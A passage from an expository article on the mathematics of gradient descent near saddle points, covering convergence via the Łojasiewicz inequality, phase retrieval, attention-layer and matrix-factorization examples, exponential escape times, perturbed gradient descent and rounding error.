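for r < 1, and f = 0 for r ≥ 1. A trajectory that starts on the curve θ = 1/(1 − r²) stays on it and winds around the origin infinitely often as r tends to 1. Every point of the unit circle is an accumulation point, so the trajectory has no limit.

The points of the circle are minima of f, but we can turn them into strict saddles by adding a third variable z and subtracting z²/2. The spiral in the plane z = 0 then approaches a circle of strict saddles without converging to any of them. Starting points that produce this spiral are still rare in this example, because z grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. But the statement that gradient descent avoids strict saddles does not cover these starting points.

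This matters for neural networks because Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe ridges of strict saddles as typical of the loss functions of ResNet image-recognition networks. Their theorem rules out SGD approaching such a ridge, whether or not the iterates converge to a single point.

### Isolated critical points

Lee and colleagues give two ways to prove that a limit exists. The simpler one assumes that all critical points are isolated and that the set where f is at most c is bounded and closed for every c. If α is below 1/L, each step satisfies

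f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (α/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖².

So f never increases, and the iterates stay in the bounded set where f is at most f(x₀). The total decrease is finite, so the gradients tend to zero, and so do the step lengths.

The bounded set contains only finitely many critical points, because infinitely many would accumulate at a critical point that was not isolated. We can put small, separate balls around these points. Outside the balls, the gradient's length stays above some positive number, so after some step the run is always inside one of the balls. Once the steps are shorter than the gaps between the balls, the run cannot move from one ball to another. The balls can be as small as we like, so the run converges.

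Neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption. Even the minima of ½(uv − 1)² form a hyperbola.

### The Łojasiewicz inequality

The other way allows curves and surfaces of critical points. Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved in the 1960s that a real-analytic function cannot be too flat near a critical point x* in comparison with its height. There are constants m > 0 and a < 1 such that, near x*,

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ m|f(x) − f(x*)|ᵃ.

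For x²/2 at the origin we can take a = 1/2, and for x⁴ we can take a = 3/4. The function e^(−1/x²), extended by 0 at the origin, is smooth but not analytic there, and no a below 1 works. The spiral function is similarly flat at the unit circle.

The inequality bounds the length of the run's path. Let x* be an accumulation point and let Dₖ = f(xₖ) − f(x*). This is positive at every step unless the run has already stopped. Since a step has length α‖∇f(xₖ)‖, the earlier estimate becomes

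Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ ½‖∇f(xₖ)‖ · ‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖.

The function D¹⁻ᵃ is concave in D, so

Dₖ¹⁻ᵃ − Dₖ₊₁¹⁻ᵃ ≥ (1 − a)Dₖ⁻ᵃ(Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁) ≥ ½(1 − a)m‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖.

When we add this up over all steps from k onwards, the left-hand side telescopes. The remaining path therefore has length at most

2Dₖ¹⁻ᵃ/((1 − a)m).

For x²/2 this bound is 2|xₖ|, twice the true remaining distance.

We used the inequality at every step, but it holds only in some ball around x*. Because the run comes arbitrarily close to x* and Dₖ tends to zero, we can choose a step at which the run is within half the ball's radius of x* and the bound on its remaining length is also below half the radius. The rest of the run is too short to leave the ball, so the estimate stays valid. A path of finite length has a limit, which must be x*.

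For a real-analytic f and α < 1/L, every run therefore either converges to a critical point or diverges to infinity. By the avoidance theorem, for almost every starting point, if the run converges, the Hessian at its limit has no negative eigenvalue.

Lee and colleagues also use the exponent to derive how fast the iterates converge to a minimum. The error shrinks exponentially if a is at most 1/2, and otherwise at least as fast as a constant times 1/k^((1−a)/(2a−1)). For x⁴, this gives a rate of 1/√k.

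Musat and Boumal prove the same alternative for their modified line search, without assuming a global Lipschitz constant. Armijo's condition requires f to fall by at least r‖∇f(xₖ)‖ times the length of the step, which is the inequality above with r in place of ½. Their proof assumes the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a generalisation of the Łojasiewicz inequality that many non-analytic functions also satisfy. Under this assumption, the iterates either leave every bounded set or converge to a single point, for every starting point and every initial step size ᾱ. For almost every ᾱ and almost every starting point, any limit is a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

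Gradient descent with a large constant step size α may increase f, so neither argument applies. It still avoids strict saddles for almost every α, but it may settle into a cycle, as it does on ½(uv − 1)² with α = 1.1.

### Which starting points the theorem covers

Any initial distribution with a density is enough, even a Gaussian concentrated tightly around a saddle. But some common ways of choosing initial weights don't use a distribution with a density, such as setting all weights to zero. For ½(uv − 1)², this starts gradient descent exactly at the saddle (0, 0).

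Exact symmetry has a similar effect. Suppose two neurons in the same layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights. Their gradients are then identical, so gradient descent keeps the neurons identical at every step. The run stays in a lower-dimensional subspace, and a minimum within that subspace can be a saddle of the full loss.

Nesterov's function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 shows this if we set x = (a + b)/√2 and y = (a − b)/√2. Exchanging the weights a and b only changes the sign of y, so it leaves f unchanged. If a and b start equal, then y = 0, and gradient descent with α below 1 converges to the saddle. A random difference between them, however small, prevents this with probability one.

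Gradient descent can converge to a minimum even from a starting point in a null set. For example, it does so on ½(uv − 1)² from (1, 0) with α = 0.2, although (1, 0) lies on the u-axis, which is a null set. The theorem doesn't determine whether such starting points lead to saddles. If all possible starting points lie on a surface, we have to show that the ones leading to saddles form a null set within that surface.

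### Problems where every other critical point is strict

Lee and colleagues list several problems for which others had shown that every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. These include principal component analysis, a form of tensor factorization, phase retrieval and dictionary learning (finding a set of vectors such that each data point is a combination of a few of them). In 2016, Rong Ge, Jason Lee and Tengyu Ma proved one of the first such results for low-rank matrix factorization. Their proof covers a form of matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix's missing entries.

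In phase retrieval, one tries to recover a vector z from measurements that lose the sign or phase. In the real case, one knows the numbers (aᵢᵀz)² for random vectors aᵢ and minimises the average of ¼((aᵢᵀx)² − (aᵢᵀz)²)². With Gaussian aᵢ and ‖z‖ = 1, the average tends to the following function as the number of measurements grows:

f(x) = ¾‖x‖⁴ − ½‖x‖² − (xᵀz)² + ¾.

Its gradient is (3‖x‖² − 1)x − 2(xᵀz)z, and its Hessian is

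(3‖x‖² − 1)I + 6xxᵀ − 2zzᵀ.

There are three kinds of critical point:

- At x = z and x = −z, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 6. These are the global minima, and both are correct answers because the measurements do not determine the sign.
- At the origin, the eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so it is a maximum.
- At every x perpendicular to z with ‖x‖² = 1/3, the curvature in the direction of z is −2, so these points are strict saddles.

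In three dimensions the saddles form a circle, so the argument for isolated critical points does not apply. But f is a polynomial, so it satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality. It is also coercive, so the iterates stay bounded if the step size is small enough given the value of f at the starting point. Gradient descent therefore converges to z or −z from almost every starting point.

Ju Sun, Qing Qu and John Wright proved that, with enough random measurements, the function for finitely many measurements very probably has a similar landscape. Their algorithm used second derivatives to escape saddles. Lee and colleagues report that the same group also ran plain gradient descent from 100 random starts, and that it reliably reached minima as good as those found by the second-derivative algorithm, which needs more computation.

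### An attention layer

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) used the argument in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* to analyse how a simplified attention layer learns. Each input is a sequence of random d-dimensional vectors, called tokens. One token, at a random position, has a mean that points in an unknown direction k*, and the others have mean zero. The correct output is that token's component along another unknown direction v*, perpendicular to k*, plus noise. If there are many equally likely positions, the best linear model is barely more accurate than always predicting zero.

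The attention layer predicts

Σᵢ erf(λXᵢᵀk) Xᵢᵀv,

where Xᵢ is the i-th token, λ is a positive constant and erf is an S-shaped odd function with values between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the unit vectors k, which should pick out the relevant token, and v, which should read off its value. The method is Riemannian gradient descent on the expected squared error R. The proof has five steps:

1. **Reduce the problem to two numbers.** Let M be the set of pairs (k, v) for which kᵀv*, vᵀk* and kᵀv are all zero. Reversing the signs of all three products leaves R unchanged, so the derivatives of R with respect to them vanish on M, and a run that starts on M stays there. On M, R depends only on κ = kᵀk* and ν = vᵀv*, which lie between −1 and 1.
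2. **Find the possible limits.** For small steps, R never rises and the step lengths tend to zero. Every accumulation point satisfies (1 − κ²)∂R/∂κ = 0 and (1 − ν²)∂R/∂ν = 0. The derivative ∂R/∂ν is zero only if κ = 0, and ∂R/∂κ is zero only if ν = erf(cκ) for a certain constant c. If κ = 0, then ν = 0 too. Otherwise ν must be 1 or −1, and then κ must also be 1 or −1, because erf never reaches these values. This leaves the centre of the square and its four corners.
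3. **Show that a limit exists.** The steps tend to zero and there are only five possible accumulation points, so the run converges to one of them.
4. **Exclude two corners.** R has its maximum at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Since R cannot rise, a run can end at one of these corners only if it starts there.
5. **Exclude the centre.** The centre is a strict saddle, where the derivative of the iteration map has one eigenvalue between 0 and 1 and one above 1. Shub's theorem gives a curve that contains every run that stays nearby. The map is one-to-one on the square and its derivative is invertible, so the preimages of this curve are null.

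The remaining corners are (1, 1), where k = k* and v = v*, and (−1, −1), where k = −k* and v = −v*. Both give the same predictions because erf is odd. So from almost every starting point on M, the layer learns the two hidden directions.

"Almost every" means all but a set of zero volume within M. The pairs of unit vectors form a space of dimension 2d − 2, and M has three fewer dimensions, so it has measure zero in that space. We also can't choose to start on M, because it depends on the unknown k* and v*. Random unit vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a random start is close to M, but the proof does not show that the run then approaches M.

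In experiments with d = 400, Marion and colleagues found that runs from random starts approached M and recovered both directions when λ decreased during training. With a constant λ, which the theorem assumes, the runs did not do this consistently. The proof also uses the exact expected error instead of a finite data set and gives no rate of convergence.

### Rank-one matrix factorization

In rank-one factorization one writes a matrix of rank one as a product of two vectors. After a rotation and rescaling, Moon reduces gradient descent on the squared error to four numbers, with the loss

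f(a, b, u, v) = ½[(ab − 1)² + a²v² + b²u² + u²v²].

Here a and b are the components of the two vectors along the target, and u and v measure the rest of each vector. When u = v = 0, this is the two-weight loss from before.

The global minima are the points with ab = 1 and u = v = 0. The other critical points have a = b = 0 and either u = 0 or v = 0, so they form two lines that cross at the origin. At (0, 0, u, 0) the Hessian has the eigenvalue

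(u² − √(u⁴ + 4))/2.

This is always negative, so every saddle is strict, although the negative curvature becomes very weak for large u. The avoidance theorem rules out convergence to any of these saddles from almost every starting point, but it does not show that the iterates converge.

For small steps, the Łojasiewicz argument closes this gap. But Moon allows step sizes up to 1, and then the loss can rise, as it did for the two-weight loss in the run from (4, 0.26) with α = 0.2. Moon therefore replaces the loss with a different measure of progress. For each δ between 0 and 2, consider the ellipsoid

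δ(a² + b² + u² + v²) − δ²ab + δ² ≤ 4.

These ellipsoids shrink as δ grows. Almost every point lies on the boundary of exactly one of them, and we can label the point with the corresponding δ. Moon proves that if δ is above α, one step from this boundary leads strictly inside the ellipsoid, unless the point is critical. For u = v = 0 this follows from a short formula. After the step, the left-hand side minus 4 equals

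−α(δ − α)(4 − δ²)(1 − ab)².

So δ rises at every step and tends to a limit δ*. In the run from (4, 0.26), it rises from about 0.25 to 1.65, even while the loss is increasing.

If δ* is below 2, every accumulation point is a critical point on the boundary of the limiting ellipsoid. There are at most eight such points, four minima with a² + b² = 4/δ* and four saddles with u² or v² equal to (4 − δ*²)/δ*. The steps tend to zero, so the run converges to one of these points, and the avoidance theorem excludes the saddles for almost every start. Because δ* varies with the start, uncountably many saddles are possible limits, but the theorem still applies by the usual countable-cover argument.

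If δ* equals 2, the run approaches the segment where a = b, u = v = 0 and a² ≤ 2. On this segment each step multiplies a by 1 + α − αa², and for α below 1 every nonzero a tends to 1 or −1. Moon extends this result to runs that approach the segment without reaching it by studying which sets of accumulation points are possible under the map. For α below 1, gradient descent therefore converges to a global minimum from almost every start inside the ellipsoid with δ = α.

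The ellipsoid argument does not always prove that gradient descent converges to a single point. Moon also considers approximating a matrix that has several equal nonzero singular values by a rank-one matrix. In that case, the minima on a single boundary can form a continuum. Under a stronger condition on the starting point, the proof shows that the distance to the set of minima tends to zero, but not that gradient descent converges to one of them.

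### Deep networks and poor minima

These proofs depend on complete knowledge of the critical points, which nobody has for a realistic deep network, but some of the conditions can still be checked. If the activation functions are analytic, the squared error on a finite data set is analytic too. Gradient descent with steps small enough to satisfy the decrease estimate then either converges or leaves every bounded set. With the cross-entropy loss, no finite weights reach a loss of zero, so a run whose loss tends to zero must have unbounded weights.

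The strict saddle property is harder to obtain for deep networks. Kenji Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared error is global. But with three or more weight matrices, such networks also have saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. For most deep networks, we therefore know at best that if gradient descent converges, its limit almost surely has no direction of negative curvature.

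Even a local minimum can be a poor solution. Take a network with one ReLU neuron and output c + v·max(wx + b, 0), and suppose all inputs x lie between 0 and 1. If b and w + b are both negative at the start, the neuron is inactive on every input, and gradient descent only adjusts c. With a suitable step size, it converges to the best constant output, which is a local minimum because small enough changes to the weights leave the neuron inactive. If the initial w and b are independent standard normal variables, b and w + b are both negative with probability 3/8.

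Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees only local minima. For phase retrieval and rank-one factorization, a separate analysis of the loss shows that every local minimum is global.

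## How long gradient descent takes to leave a saddle

Gradient descent can stay near a saddle for arbitrarily many steps, even when the stable set has measure zero. A run that starts very close to the stable set behaves almost like one that converges, and it moves away from the saddle only after many steps. At a single strict saddle, this delay is short for most starting points. But a function can lead gradient descent past many saddles in a row, and the total time can then grow exponentially with the number of saddles.

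### One saddle

Let y be the coordinate along a direction with negative curvature λ. Near the saddle, each step multiplies y by about 1 + α|λ|, so y grows from y₀ to a distance r in about

log(r/|y₀|) / log(1 + α|λ|)

steps. For λ = −1 and α = 1/12, growing from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 takes log(10⁵)/log(13/12), or about 144 steps. A start ten times closer to the stable set adds 29 steps. Since y₀ can be arbitrarily small, no number of steps is enough for every start.

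Long delays from an unlucky starting point are rare, however. If y₀ is uniformly distributed between −r and r, the probability that the run is still within distance r after k steps is (1 + α|λ|)⁻ᵏ. In the example, this is (12/13)ᵏ, which is about 1 in 100,000 for k = 144. The average time to leave is 1 + 1/(α|λ|) steps, or 13. Weak curvature delays the run more than an unlucky starting point does. With λ = −0.01, the average is 1,201 steps.

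The number of variables has little effect on the escape time. In n dimensions, a random displacement of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√n along any given direction. With a million variables, y therefore starts about a thousand times smaller, which adds about 86 steps in the example. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small network. From small random weights, training first approaches a saddle that reflects a symmetry of the problem. In the experiments, the time to break this symmetry grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the dimension, while the time from there to a global minimum hardly changed.

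### How a run can bring itself close to a stable set

These estimates assume that y₀ is a typical random number when the run reaches the saddle. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows how this assumption can fail. It begins with x² − y² near its saddle at the origin. With α = 1/4, each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. If every starting point lies in the band |y| ≤ 1.5⁻ᴷ, every run needs at least K steps to reach |y| = 1.

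A run that starts outside such a thin band can still move into one. In the next example, a long slope with the formula −4x + y² leads down to the same saddle. On the slope, each step moves x by 1 and halves y. A run that starts R units away therefore arrives with y about 2ᴿ times smaller, and needs about 1.7R further steps at the saddle to make up for this.

Du and colleagues call both examples unnatural, because an exponentially long delay requires an exponentially thin band or an exponentially long slope. Their main construction avoids this by having gradient descent approach the next saddle while it is still waiting near the current one.

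### A chain of saddles

Suppose f has a saddle at the origin with curvature −q along x₁ and curvature p > 0 along x₂. Once x₁ has grown large enough, the formula for f changes so that x₁ settles in a well and the curvature along x₂ becomes −q. Gradient descent therefore leaves the first saddle and moves towards a second one, whose stable set is the line x₂ = 0.

While gradient descent spends t steps near the first saddle, x₂ shrinks because it is multiplied by (1 − αp)ᵗ. Near the second saddle, each step multiplies x₂ by only 1 + αq. Comparing logarithms shows that x₂ needs at least (p/q)t steps to grow back to its earlier size.

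The n variables escape one at a time, and each shrinks while gradient descent is near the earlier saddles. If getting past the first k saddles takes T steps, getting past the next one takes at least (p/q)T more. Each additional saddle therefore multiplies the total time by at least 1 + p/q.

We can see the effect in a simplified version with p = q = 1 and α = 0.1. Every variable starts at 0.5, and the next variable starts growing when the current one reaches 1. Leaving the first ten saddles takes 8, 17, 35, 74, 156, 328, 691, 1,455, 3,063 and 6,449 steps, respectively. When the run reaches the tenth saddle, the variable that has to grow is about 10⁻²⁶⁷.

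Turning this idea into a theorem requires a smooth function on the whole space. Du and colleagues join the quadratic pieces with polynomials so that the second derivatives are continuous. They then reflect the function in every coordinate, which gives 2ⁿ minima and puts the saddles in the interior of the domain, and extend it to all of n-dimensional space using a theorem by Hassler Whitney.

The starting point is drawn uniformly from the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The bounds on f and the Lipschitz constants of its gradient and Hessian grow at most polynomially with n. For step sizes up to 1/L, gradient descent then stays at least a fixed distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in n.

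The proof sets p/q = e, which gives a lower bound of (1 + e)ⁿ⁻¹ steps, or about 136,000 for n = 10 and 69 billion for n = 20. The bound holds for every starting point in the cube. A rescaled version of the function causes the same delay from Gaussian starting points, with high probability. The avoidance theorem still holds for this function, but in practice gradient descent takes too long to reach the limit that the theorem describes.

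Du and colleagues also ran gradient descent on this function with 5 and 10 variables, for p/q = 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and with α = 1/(2p). The value of f fell in stages, with one flat stretch for each saddle. Each flat stretch was longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, which increased with p/q, in line with the predicted factors of 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. When they added occasional random kicks to gradient descent, all the stretches had about the same length.

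The number of saddles matters more here than the number of variables. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, arranges n saddles in the plane like a flight of stairs, so that gradient descent moves alternately right and up. Each coordinate shrinks near one saddle and grows near the next, and the time spent near each saddle is about p/q times the time spent near the previous one. The function has a Lipschitz gradient but lacks second derivatives at some points, and Zuo leaves a smoother example to future work.

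### Perturbed gradient descent

Perturbed gradient descent, the version with random kicks, comes from *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017). It takes ordinary gradient steps while the gradient is large. When the gradient's length falls below a threshold, the method adds a kick, a random vector drawn uniformly from a small ball of radius r, then resumes ordinary steps. It must take a fixed number of steps before it can add another kick. If f has not fallen by a set amount by the end of those steps, the method stops and returns the point from just before the kick.

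The aim is to find a point where the gradient has length at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. If all saddles are strict and ε is small enough, such a point is close to a local minimum under a quantitative version of the strict saddle condition. Let Δ be the difference between f at the start and its minimum value. With probability at least 1 − δ, perturbed gradient descent finds such a point within a number of steps of order

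(LΔ/ε²) · log⁴(nLΔ/(ε²δ)).

Plain gradient descent needs on the order of LΔ/ε² steps to find a point with a small gradient, which could be a saddle. Ruling out strict saddles therefore adds only the logarithmic factor. Ge and colleagues had earlier analyzed a method that adds noise at every step, and their bound on the number of steps grew at least like n⁴.

A small random kick is enough because it is unlikely to land on a stuck point, meaning a point in the ball around the saddle from which gradient descent fails to lower f sufficiently in the time allowed. For a quadratic function with one direction e of negative curvature, the stuck points form a thin, flat disc around the stable set. For other functions the disc bends, and Jin and colleagues compare it to a thin pancake. Unlike the stable set, this region has positive volume, so they need an upper bound on its thickness to show that the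 kick will probably miss it.

The proof of the bound does not require knowing the pancake's shape. If two starting points in the ball differ only along e, the gap between their runs grows exponentially. The runs therefore cannot both stay near the saddle for long, and a run that moves far away must have lowered f. So if the points are far enough apart, at least one of them is not stuck. This means that on every line parallel to e, the stuck points fit into an interval of length δr/√n. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies within a few multiples of r/√n of its central slice, so the stuck points fill at most a fraction of about δ of the ball.

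Let χ be the logarithm. Its fourth power comes from multiplying the escape time for one saddle by the number of escapes. With a step size of order 1/L and curvature −√(ρε), the estimate for one saddle gives an escape time of order χL/√(ρε). During this time, f is guaranteed to fall by an amount of order √(ε³/ρ)/χ³. Since f can fall by at most Δ in total, there are at most about χ³Δ√(ρ/ε³) escapes, and the product is of order χ⁴LΔ/ε².

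On Du and colleagues' function, the kick typically resets the next variable to about r/√n, however small it has become, so each saddle takes about as long to leave as the one before. Perturbed gradient descent gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ⁿ.

Later work has refined these rates. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) gives a method that takes about log n steps to find a direction of negative curvature, then makes a larger move along it. For fixed ε, each escape lowers f by a fixed amount instead of an amount of order 1/log³ n. For stochastic gradients, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound of order n/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

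*Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) gives an explicit bound of about (8L/√(ρε)) · log(16nM/δ) gradient evaluations for one escape, where M bounds the number of escapes. Increasing the number of variables n from a thousand to a million adds about 55L/√(ρε) evaluations to each escape. Because M is of order LΔ/ε², the total bound grows like ε^(−5/2) as ε shrinks, faster than the earlier ε⁻².

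### Leaving quickly without noise

Gradient descent can also leave a saddle quickly without a perturbation if it arrives with a large enough component along the unstable directions. In *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2021) derive a sufficient condition for a run that enters a ball of radius ε around a strict saddle to leave it within O(log(1/ε)) steps. They call this a linear exit time, following *Exit Time Analysis of Gradient Descent Trajectories* (2020), which analysed approximate trajectories.

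In the quadratic case, if the unstable component is a fraction s of the ball's radius on entry, it has to grow by a factor of 1/s, which takes log(1/s)/log(1 + α|λ|) steps. This is of order log(1/ε) as long as s is no smaller than some fixed power of ε, which shows the kind of condition to expect in general. In the chain of saddles, s is exponentially small in the time already spent, so the condition fails at the later saddles.

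Dixit and colleagues also prove that, within a somewhat larger ball, the distance to the saddle first decreases and then increases until the run leaves the ball. Their modified algorithm checks the condition near each saddle and takes a single step based on second derivatives if the condition fails. They contrast their time bound for a series of saddles, which is not exponential in the dimension, with the exponential bound. The two are consistent because the exponential bound applies to plain gradient descent without the extra step.

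Randomness can also help methods that use second derivatives throughout. *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* (2026) adds random perturbations to the subproblem that such a method solves at each step, which makes the inner solver likely to detect the negative curvature. The paper proves a bound on the escape time near saddles with a nonsingular Hessian.

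### Do real losses contain such chains?

Du and colleagues call their function non-pathological because it is smooth and the starting distribution is ordinary. The minima lie outside the starting cube, which Du and colleagues argue is common in practice. A Gaussian starting point in high dimensions almost always lies in a thin shell, and training often ends outside that shell. They expect a similar result to hold when the minima are inside the starting region, but they don't prove it.

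Some observations support the view that saddles cause serious delays. *Escaping Saddle Points Efficiently with Occupation-Time-Adapted Perturbations* (2020) calls saddles the main bottleneck for gradient descent in many nonconvex problems, and cites experiments in which gradient descent and Adam appeared to be trapped at them. Gradient noise does not always prevent these delays. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with SGD, runs began to leave saddles of the kind they call Type II only long after training had started.

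Musat and Boumal take the more optimistic view that a nearby saddle may slow progress but rarely attracts the iterates. Du and colleagues themselves mention that when gradient descent computes the square root of a matrix from a reasonable random start, it stays away from all the saddles and converges efficiently.

A long series of saddles does not by itself imply exponential time. Consider

½(uv − 1)² + ½(wz − ½)²,

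the sum of two losses of the two-weight kind, and start with all four weights at 0.001 and α = 0.1. At first u and v grow by 10% per step, and w and z by 5%. After 67 steps, u and v have reached about 0.5, and the run is heading for the saddle (1, 1, 0, 0). But w and z have meanwhile grown to about 0.026, so the run is farther from this saddle's stable set than it was at the start. The two waits overlap instead of multiplying.

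The difference comes from the curvature at the earlier saddle along the direction gradient descent will later follow to escape the next one. In Du and colleagues' function this curvature is positive, so the later variable shrinks near the earlier saddle, whereas in the sum of two losses it is negative, so the later variables already grow there. A plateau in a training curve is therefore weak evidence about whether the next one will be longer. The exponential theorem shows that smoothness and a random start are not enough for a polynomial time bound, but it does not establish how often networks have positive curvature in these directions.

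Deep networks can also be slow to leave a saddle because it is degenerate, as the origin is for the loss ½(uvw − 1)². If u = v = w is small, each step adds about αu² to u, instead of αu as in the two-weight loss. With α = 0.1, u takes nearly 1,000 steps to grow from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with about 40 for two weights. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) analyses the first escape in deep networks with nonlinear activation functions. The layers stay approximately balanced during this escape, much as the differences u² − v² are conserved in the three-weight loss. This balance reduces the problem to the growth of a single signal.

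### Rounding error

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a run that starts exactly on the stable set may not stay on it. Whether it stays depends on how the set lies relative to the coordinate axes.

If the stable set is a coordinate axis, as for x²/2 − y²/2, the computed gradient has a y-component of exactly zero when y = 0, so rounding introduces no error in y and the run converges to the saddle on a computer too. Similarly, two neurons with identical weights stay identical if the computer performs the same operations for both.

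If the stable set is curved or tilted, rounding usually pushes the run off it, like a very small kick. The map (x/2, 2y − x²) has the stable set y = (4/7)x², which contains the point (1, 4/7). Standard double precision cannot store 4/7 exactly, and the error is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The deviation from the parabola doubles at every step, so after 52 steps y is about −0.14 instead of practically zero. The same issue is familiar from the power method, which finds an eigenvector for a matrix's largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start* notes that the method fails if the starting vector is orthogonal to the eigenspace of the largest eigenvalue, and since that space is usually unknown, a random start is the natural choice.

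Rounding can also keep gradient descent near a saddle that it would leave in exact arithmetic. Double-precision numbers just above 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Suppose a saddle lies at y = 1, with λ = −1 and α = 1/12. If y exceeds 1 by less than about 10⁻¹⁵, the next step should change it by less than half the spacing, so the computer rounds the result back to the current y. *On the Convergence of the Gradient Descent Method* (2023) identifies a similar regime for functions without saddles, where the gradient is close to the rounding precision and rounding errors alone determine the update.

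In a simulation with nine saddles, Zuo found that gradient descent eventually stopped permanently at one of them. While the run was near the previous saddle, rounding had placed the other coordinate exactly on the centre line, which is the stable set of the next saddle. A chain of saddles makes such rounding likely because it drives the next variable ever closer to its critical value. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 added at every step, the method reached the minimum.
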